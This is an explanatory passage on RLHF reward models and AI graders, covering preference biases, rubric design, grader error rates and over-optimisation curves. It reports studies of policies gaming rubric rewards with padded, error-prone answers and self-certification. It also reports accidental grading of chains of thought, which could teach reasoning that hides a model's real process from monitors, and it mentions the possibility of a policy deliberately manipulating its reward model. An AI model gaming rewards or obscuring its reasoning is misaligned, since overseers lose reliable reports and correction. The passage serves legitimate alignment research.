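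Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, the public collection on which these models had trained. When only one of two responses contained jargon, raters had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 54.4% win rate corresponds to a score advantage of just 0.18 points. That advantage rarely matters when two responses differ in substance, but it decides every comparison in which they differ only in jargon, so a weak tendency in the data can become a firm rule in the model. Jargon may also accompany real expertise in ordinary responses, whereas the rewritten ones contain the jargon without the expertise. Some of the 39.4% is probably noise from close calls, since there were only 100 pairs per feature and people disagree with each other about such pairs.

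Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied how training on the HH-RLHF dataset changes a preference model by comparing two open models, one of which had also been trained on it. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature was worth. Harmlessness, which the dataset was meant to encourage, rose from −0.85 to +2.09 points. Eloquence, which was not a target, fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but was still rewarded. Rewording a sample of responses lowered the model's agreement with the human choices from 74% to 71%, and the only feature with a significant effect was how positive the text sounded.

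Even before the rewording, the model trained on HH-RLHF scored the rejected response higher in 26% of that dataset's pairs. In 8% of pairs, the model without this training matched the raters' choice and the model with it did not. Many of the labels were doubtful, so these mismatches are not necessarily failures of learning. GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the raters' in only 34% of the pairs where both models differed from the raters, compared with 86% where both models matched them. Its labels showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. When a preference model's scores contradict the raters' labels, the scores may therefore sometimes be more accurate, although GPT-4 Turbo and the preference models could also share a bias.

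Other preferences come from the language model that the developer started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had preference models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". Ten leading models split the same way, with those built on Gemma leaning towards words about relationships and those built on Llama towards words about individual achievement. The original language models differed in this way before any training on preferences.

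Christian and colleagues then trained their own preference models on identical data to see whether human judgements would erase the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 or more. HelpSteer3 is less than half that size, and even 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap for models built on Qwen, a third family. The experiment covered only one-word answers and a few kinds of value, but it shows that part of the score doesn't come from the raters.

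Developers can try to remove an unwanted preference once they know about it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated response loses, which lowered the rate of conflict with human judges from 39.4% to 32.5%. But removing one preference can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a preference model and subtracted points for length. The responses became shorter, but the Llama model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible. Length and confidence had both raised the score, and penalizing length made confidence a more valuable way to raise it.

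### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

The simplest test of a preference model is to hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the model picks the response that the raters chose. This measures how well the model predicts approval, so a model that has learned the raters' blind spots will score well. Benchmarks can come closer to measuring quality by using responses whose correctness someone has checked.

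*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is a benchmark of this kind. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In most of the benchmark, the preference model must score one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The six subsets cover factual accuracy, precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In the last subset, a model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any of the right ones. The best model at publication averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

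Researchers still use the benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, tests AI judges on five of its six subsets. Other benchmarks test different things. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small changes in content and resistance to differences in style, and RMB, which covers 49 real-world scenarios.

Checked answers don't remove every shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) applied a tool for finding superficial cues to RewardBench 2. In the subset on staying on topic, length and formatting often revealed which responses were wrong, and in the safety subset, apologetic refusals always corresponded to the same verdict. The tool found no such cues in the subset on precise instructions, where the best model had its lowest score. High scores on the other two subsets may therefore overstate how well preference models judge content. The labels for factual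 accuracy have a different weakness, because they rely on agreement between two language models and people only spot-checked them.

A developer mostly wants to know whether a better benchmark score leads to a better policy. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the top models' scores on the original RewardBench had come to correlate negatively with the results of training policies with them. Malik and colleagues tested their new version of the benchmark in two ways. They first used 113 preference models for *best-of-N* selection, in which a fixed policy writes several responses, 16 in this case, and the preference model picks one. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the selected responses' performance on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills.

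The results of reinforcement learning were much harder to predict from benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues used 17 different preference models to train the same policy, an early version of Tülu 3 8B that averaged 54.1 on nine tests beforehand. The weakest preference models produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to roughly the 60.3 that DPO reached on similar data. Preference models built from a different starting model than the policy did considerably worse, and some of the highest scorers on the benchmark barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading preference model's recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading that preference model.

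Best-of-N and reinforcement learning differ in which responses the preference model has to judge. Best-of-N selects from the responses of an unchanged policy, which resemble those in a benchmark. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, which begins to write responses that no benchmark contains. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this limits any test on a fixed set of responses. When a developer corrects a preference model for one bias, such a test can't establish whether the correction removed the bias, shifted it to another feature or made the trained policy worse, even if every label in the test is right. They recommend optimising at least two policies against the corrected score and measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of their responses. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

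## Using AI models as graders

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a language model's judgements instead. An *AI grader* reads a prompt, one or more responses and written instructions, and returns a choice or a score. RLHF that uses these judgements in place of human ones is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). According to Lambert, AI feedback began with choices between two responses and has more recently extended to detailed checklists, for tasks that no automatic test can check. A grader replaces the human rater, unlike AI models that write critiques for raters or filter the ratings that users give.

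### Choosing between responses by written principles

Anthropic developed the earliest version of this approach. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harm without collecting human judgements about harm. They started from a model trained with human feedback to be helpful, which would also help with harmful requests.

In the first stage, this model corrected its own answers. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then prompted it to point out what was harmful in that answer and rewrite it to remove the harm. The new version advised against the hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The model produced four such revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, each time following a principle picked at random from a list of 16. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned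 a pretrained model on the revisions and on helpful answers to ordinary requests.

The second stage used an AI grader. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a separate language model received both, labelled (A) and (B), along with a principle for choosing between them. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities the grader assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next token as the label. If the grader puts 60% on (A) and 40% on (B), the preference model learns to predict a 60% chance that (A) wins, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means scoring (A) 0.41 points higher than (B). A label that only named (A) as the winner would instead push the two scores as far apart as training allows. The preference model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons about harm and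 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The researchers then trained the policy on the preference model's scores, as in RLHF.

Bai and colleagues also had the grader reason step by step before choosing, which clearly improved accuracy on 438 test comparisons among larger models. But the grader had usually picked one response by the end of its reasoning, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target score difference between the two responses to at most 0.41 points.

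Crowd workers found the assistant trained with AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human judgements of harm. The comparison was not quite even, because these workers were told to prefer responses that explained their objections over evasive ones. The human judgements used for training came from an earlier period, when raters simply picked the less harmful response and so often rewarded evasion. Part of the advantage therefore probably reflects the change of instructions. Still, AI feedback has a real benefit when instructions change, because a developer can rewrite a grader's principle in minutes, while new human judgements would have to be collected.

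A list of 16 principles is also short enough for people to read and debate, unlike tens of thousands of comparisons, which nobody could read and summarize. But the grader still has to interpret words like "wise" and "polite" in each case. Models trained for too long became overly harsh, or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most of the hostile prompts. The researchers reworded the principles to discourage overreaction. This seemed to help, although they judged the improvement by reading responses and did not measure it.

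### How AI feedback compares with human feedback

Bai and colleagues mixed human and AI judgements without testing one directly against the other. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran that test at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one preference model on human comparisons and another on comparisons by PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, and used each to train a policy. People then judged the policies' responses.

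| Human verdict | Policy trained on AI feedback | Policy trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Response to a sensitive prompt judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

People judged 64% of the starting model's responses harmless. When they directly compared the policy trained on AI labels with the one trained on human labels, they chose the AI-trained policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, which is no detectable difference. Both policies wrote longer responses than the starting model, but they still beat it after an adjustment for length. Combining the two kinds of label brought no improvement over human labels alone. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

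The result comes from old models and concerns only approval. It shows that an AI grader could replace human raters on everyday summaries and conversations, where people liked the resulting outputs equally well. If people and PaLM 2 both rated confident wrong answers too highly, people would still have liked the two policies' outputs equally well.

### Scoring responses directly

An AI grader doesn't have to work through a preference model. Lee and colleagues also tried having PaLM 2 rate each response from 1 to 10 during training. They took the probability that the grader gave to each rating and calculated the average:

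score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

A grader that puts 20% probability on a rating of 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8 gives a score of 7.1, the weighted average. This separates responses that would all receive a 7 if the grader had to give a single whole-number rating. The researchers then rescaled the score to lie between −1 and 1 and used it as the reward.

Direct scoring avoids a problem with preference models, which are trained on the starting policy's responses and fit its responses less well as the policy changes. People preferred the directly scored policy's summaries 60% of the time over those of a policy whose preference model was trained on the same small grader's choices. For helpful dialogue, the grader and the starting policy were the same model. People still preferred the trained policy's replies to the starting model's 66% of the time, so a model can evidently recognise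 some improvements that it doesn't reliably produce.

Lee and colleagues also had the grader explain its view of two responses before choosing between them. This consistently brought its choices closer to human ones, while longer instructions and worked examples helped only on certain tasks. Other researchers have since trained graders to write such evaluations. Developers can inspect the explanations, but an explanation can be wrong even when the outcome is good. Bai and colleagues found that many critiques from the first stage of Constitutional AI were inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions that followed were generally less harmful.

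### Splitting quality into a rubric

A single score out of ten leaves open what the grader rewarded. A *rubric* spells this out as a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, wrote a separate rubric for every prompt and calculated the reward as

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, using a reference answer to each question. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, each classed as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). In a variant that did slightly better overall, the grader read the whole rubric, decided how to weigh the criteria, and gave one rating from 1 to 10.

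The researchers tested the policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one experiment, a policy trained on plain ratings from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%, and one trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9%. The AI-written rubrics were about as useful as rubrics written by people, which led to a score of 34.8%. In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, worked worse than rubrics written for each prompt, because it didn't cover what a particular question required.

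GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the main HealthBench test, so some of the improvement could come from learning that model's preferences. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, avoids this problem. The improvement there was smaller, with the rubric-trained policy beating the one trained on plain ratings by up to 7% in relative terms.

AI-written rubrics can also contain mistakes. One published chemistry question is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, presumably a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The rubric repeats the word and lists explaining it as an important criterion, worth about 13% of the reward under the weights above. A policy that correctly says immulcifiers don't exist could lose that part of the reward.

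### What a rubric leaves out

Even a rubric without mistakes covers only what its writer thought of. For example, a rubric for a question about treating a minor burn might have four criteria.

| Invented criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Names signs that call for a doctor | 3 | Yes | Yes |
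| Says to cover the burn loosely afterwards | 2 | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **10/10 = 1.0** | **8/10 = 0.8** |

Response A also tells the reader to rub butter into the burn, which is bad advice. No criterion mentions butter, so response A gets a perfect score and training makes answers like it more common. The grader applied the criteria correctly, so a better grader would return the same two scores.

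The developer could add a fifth criterion, "recommends putting butter on the burn", with a weight of −5. Under one common formula, a response that avoids the fault earns the 5 points, and its points are then divided by the total of 15. Response A scores 10/15, or 0.67, and response B scores 13/15, or 0.87. But the new criterion won't penalise a response that recommends toothpaste. A broader one, such as "contains no harmful advice", covers both, but it requires the kind of general judgement from the grader that the rubric was supposed to replace.

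This weakness shows up in practice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical questions with rubrics and an accurate grader. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared the trained model with the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, ratings made without the rubrics rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

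The make-up of the rubrics probably explains this. Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% depended on the response being true or leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could be wrong or misleading. During training, the policy's answers became much longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

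The evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not retrain the policy with rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline would disappear. Models also made all the comparisons, so human experts might prefer the longer answers. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, and the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspected AI-written pitfalls were too vague to penalise the errors policies actually make.

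Two recent methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the policy can't rely on any one criterion. Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best and raised the scores from a stronger grader by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and 7% on a test of research questions. However, dropping criteria doesn't help the grader penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses these gaps before training by simulating how a policy would exploit a rubric, then adjusting the rubric to detect the flaws it missed.

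Developers can also use rubrics only where they need them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one project that used verifiable rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The mixture worked better than either reward alone.

### How often graders are wrong

A grader can also misapply a good rubric. Before choosing graders for their training runs, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of five candidates with the majority verdict of their panel on responses to 2,000 prompts. The table shows the share of each candidate's verdicts that credited a criterion the panel rejected, or rejected one the panel credited.

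| Grader | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Every grader wrongly gave credit more often than it wrongly withheld it, partly because the responses failed most criteria, which left more chances for false credit. The table's percentages are shares of all verdicts, so the false-positive rate among failed criteria is higher than the table shows. GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used as their grader, did much worse than GPT-OSS-120B but is also much cheaper to run.

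Mahmoud and colleagues then examined 53,447 cases from training in which a grader gave credit that the whole panel rejected. The errors fell into three groups of similar size, which the burn rubric can illustrate:

- In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. A grader might accept "cool it under running water" with no mention of 20 minutes.
- In 34.6%, the grader filled in something the response never stated, such as concluding that the reader should cover the burn because the response lists a dressing among useful supplies.
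- In 29.4%, the response only touched on the right topic. It might mention doctors, for example, without naming any sign that calls for one.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The researchers take this as a sign that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics rather than one model's quirks. Both graders are OpenAI models, though, so their shared origin could also explain the similarity.

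With or without a rubric, the order of two responses can sway a grader's choice between them. Lee and colleagues found this effect mostly in smaller models, and countered it by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaging the answers. If a grader gives a response a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 55%. Asking twice doubles the number of calls, and it doesn't help when a grader always picks the first response, because every label is then 50%.

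Graders can also favour their own writing, or that of closely related models. This is a reason to check results with models from other developers, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel. Graders have often rewarded longer responses, but the panel marked down long answers heavily when it had no rubric and had to rate conciseness. The effect of length therefore depends partly on what the developer asks the grader to consider.

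In the crudest failures, graders approve responses with no content. Researchers reported in 2025 that some graders approved answers consisting only of a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, even when the graders had the correct answer for comparison. Developers can easily check for such faults before training by submitting blank or irrelevant responses and seeing what scores they get.

### What the grader sees

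A grader with a reference answer can compare the response to it instead of relying on its own knowledge. In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained on ratings from 1 to 10 scored 31.7% on HealthBench when the grader saw a reference answer and 23.9% when it did not. Training with rubrics produced a score of 35.9% when the model that wrote the rubrics saw reference answers and 32.0% when it did not. However, a grader will follow a reference answer that is wrong, and it may mark down a correct response that takes a different approach.

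For tasks such as repairing a program, a developer can show the grader *tool records*, which list the commands the policy ran and what they returned. Without them, the grader sees only part of what the policy did, like a human rater who reads only the final message. However, the records can run to many pages, which raises the cost of grading and makes the grader more likely to miss something.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer. A grader could use it to detect, for instance, that the policy guessed. OpenAI nevertheless aims to keep graders from scoring the reasoning during reinforcement learning, because with enough pressure a policy could learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader but no longer shows people what the policy is doing.

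Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally broken this separation. At OpenAI, graders had access to the reasoning during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while it trained Claude Mythos. The same error had affected two earlier models before anyone noticed. Redwood was more critical of Anthropic than of OpenAI in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In September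 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

### One grader for millions of judgements

The case for AI graders is strongest where people can't supply enough judgements. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset has about 20,000 prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria each, and the policy wrote 16 responses to every prompt. If the grader checks each criterion separately, a single pass through the data takes about 2.4 million yes-or-no judgements. An AI grader can make all of them without getting tired or changing its standards. If there is a flaw in the grader's instructions, the developer can correct them and grade everything again.

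The same model makes all 2.4 million judgements, however. In a dataset with thousands of raters, such as HelpSteer3, the quirks of any one person affect few comparisons. A quirk of the grader can affect every reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

grader's score = true quality + bias + noise

As with human raters, noise in an AI grader's scores largely averages out over many responses, but bias does not. The paper's examples of bias are preferences for long answers, agreement with the user, and *self-certification*, in which a response declares that it has met the requirements. A consistent grader has little noise, but its consistency may help the policy learn the bias, because the same trick earns a reward every time.

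Some of these biases probably come from people. Language models learn from human writing, and developers train many of them further on human preferences, so a grader may favor an assertive tone as human raters do. If it does, its agreement with them is poor evidence that both are right. But a grader can have far more knowledge than a typical crowd worker, especially in technical fields, and replacing the worker can then make the reward a better measure of quality.

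Using several graders from different developers reduces the influence of each model's quirks, but not of biases they all share. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel matched the verdicts of medical and science experts about as well as human experts typically match one another. The researchers still call it a stronger reference, not the truth, because its models could make the same mistakes as the graders it was used to check.

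## Optimising against the score and deciding when to stop

The score from a preference model or an AI grader is only an estimate, so a developer who trains a policy on it has to decide how strongly to optimise and when to stop.

### What the policy maximises

RLHF usually maximises this quantity:

average score − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting policy

The KL divergence is an average over the new policy's responses:

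KL = sum of [new probability × ln(new probability / starting probability)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses it used to give rarely. β is the optimisation pressure, and a larger β means a smaller penalty for the same divergence.

The best policy under this objective follows the formula behind DPO: multiply each response's starting probability by e^(β × score), then divide by Z. A short calculation shows why. Call the policy that the formula describes the target. Rewriting the score in terms of the target's probabilities, as in DPO, makes the starting probabilities cancel, and the objective for any policy becomes

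(1/β) × [ln Z − KL divergence of that policy from the target]

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy equals the target.

Suppose 20% of the starting policy's responses to a prompt contain jargon, and these score 1 while the rest score 0. With β = 2, the jargon responses get a weight of 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and the others keep a weight of 0.8. The share of responses with jargon rises to 1.48 / 2.28, or 65%. The table shows why the share stops there.

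| Share with jargon (invented example) | Average score | KL divergence | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

At β = 4, the share would reach 93%. The calculation is the same whether or not the extra point for jargon is justified, and it applies to any feature that raises the score. Shapira and colleagues use this formula to analyse one such feature, agreement with a user's false belief.

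### How developers approximate the solution

Nobody can list every possible response, so developers approach the target through many small adjustments. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, samples responses from the current policy and scores them. A second network predicts the reward. PPO makes a response more probable if its reward is higher than predicted and less probable if it is lower, and it limits how far a single update can move any probability. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, drops the second network. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 become +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Scores of 1.2, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.0 become the same numbers, so a grader's slight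 preference can change the policy as much as a strong one. Either algorithm gets close to the target only if training runs long enough and the policy network is flexible enough.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N, which generates N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, optimises against the score without any training. If 20% of a model's responses are of the top-scoring type, the chance that a sample of eight contains none of them is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so best-of-8 returns that type about 83% of the time.

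This selection also moves the output away from the starting policy. Researchers long calculated the distance as

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

which gives ln 8 − 7/8 = 1.20 for N = 8. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not the exact value. Their example is a model with two equally likely responses. However large N becomes, the most that selection can do is always return the better one, a KL divergence of ln 2 = 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. In the 20% example, the true figure is 0.92 if all responses of a type have the same score. The formula is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice in N attempts, which is normal for long answers.

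The distance grows slowly with N, from 5.9 for a thousand responses to 10.0 for 60,000. Best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the winning response's lead makes no difference. The policy must write N responses for every answer, but developers can avoid this by training the policy on the selected responses, as Meta did for Llama 2.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies it to preference models, using an existing classification of the ways that targeting a measure can make it less reliable.

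The mildest is selection for noise. Suppose that a response's score is its quality plus an independent random error, and that both follow normal distributions. Then, on average,

quality above average = score above average × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores two points above average is only one point above average in quality. As the score rises, quality rises too, but more slowly.

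A fall in quality needs another cause. A pattern that holds among ordinary responses may break down among extreme ones. Longer answers may be better up to a few paragraphs, for example, and a preference model trained only on such answers may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. A feature can also accompany quality without causing it. Padding an answer, for instance, makes it longer but no more informative. Finally, a capable policy might manipulate the preference model on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak for that and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

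### The over-optimisation curves

To find out how far a developer can safely optimise against a score, researchers have to measure quality at every stage, which would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter preference model, which they called the *gold* model, and treated its score as the true measure of quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. The researchers trained smaller *proxy* preference models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and used the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

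The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This later stage is *over-optimisation*. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, simple curves fitted the gold score's gain over the starting policy:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b·ln d)

The coefficient *a* describes the early gains, and *b* describes how quickly they erode. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is a − 2b·d for best-of-N and a − b·ln d − b for reinforcement learning.

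| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain peaks at d = | a / 2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a² / 4b | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain is back to zero at d = | a / b | e^(a/b) |

With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 for best-of-N, quality peaks one point above its starting level at *d* = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses. Halving *b* would double both the gain at the peak and the value of *d* where it occurs. Since KL divergence is the square of *d*, the developer could optimise to four times the KL divergence before quality began to fall.

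Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still fitted well. They did not test the reinforcement learning curve this way, and it can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, *a* could stay the same for every size while *b* fell as size increased. More data also helped, though less regularly. Proxies of any size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on 8,000 different comparisons made a difference, but going over the same 2,000 four times did not.

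A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar effect, so a KL limit that suits one method is a poor guide for the other.

### What the gold model leaves out

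The experiment measures the gap between a preference model and the source of its labels, but not the gap between human approval and quality. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. If raters consistently favoured confident mistakes, a gold model trained on their choices would also give those mistakes higher scores, and its score could keep rising while accuracy fell.

The gold model is fallible, and in one of their published examples it scored a worse answer higher. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy's best-of-10 answer was "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. Its best-of-30,000 answer, a sentence about potholes as a "structural vulnerability", got 0.55. Scores for a single question are erratic, though, and the curves describe averages over many questions.

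### Later tests of the result

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate preference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods such as DPO. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

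Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The best of *n* random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. A KL budget of *K* lets a policy pick the best of roughly e^K responses, but *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses and give no information about any others. The smaller of e^K and 2*M* therefore limits the gain, so the KL budget should grow with ln *M*. Ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more units of KL, while a larger increase risks over-optimisation. The rule doesn't give the size of the budget, which also depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry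 over to another.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and looked for the best gold score with *N* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a curve in √(ln *M*) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, against 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. A curve in ln *M* accounted for 99.0%, too close to tell which of the two was right in that setting. Both imply steeply diminishing returns from additional comparisons.

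The trend held when the researchers flipped a third of the labels at random, with close comparisons the most likely to flip. However, they increased *M* by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so some of the benefit may come from the greater variety of prompts. They also reweighted or selected responses from a fixed policy rather than training one, and their gold standard was again a model.

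In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies using AI graders that chose between pairs of short stories the current policy had just written. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter grader trained on Reddit votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They trained smaller graders, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its choices. Some of these smaller graders reasoned before choosing, while others answered immediately.

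At every size, the graders that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the graders that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak rating from the gold model. With 4-billion-parameter graders, the policy trained by the reasoning grader peaked at an Elo rating (calculated from wins in paired comparisons) of 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. A policy trained by the same grader model without specialised training was rated 542 at that step. Larger graders generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy.

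This is further evidence that a grader's accuracy on fixed responses is a poor guide to how it will perform in training. It is weaker evidence against having graders reason, because the two kinds of grader were also trained differently, and the gold model answered without reasoning, so its scores may be closer to those of graders that did the same. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

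### Early stopping and KL penalties

The simplest remedy is to stop training when quality peaks. In the run that fell from 803 to 501, using the version of the policy from the best step would have avoided the whole drop. The peak is hard to find because the training score keeps rising after it. A developer needs to check several saved versions of the policy against a second measure that the policy isn't trained on, such as expert judgements or tests of correctness. If that measure shares the training score's biases, it will place the peak too late.

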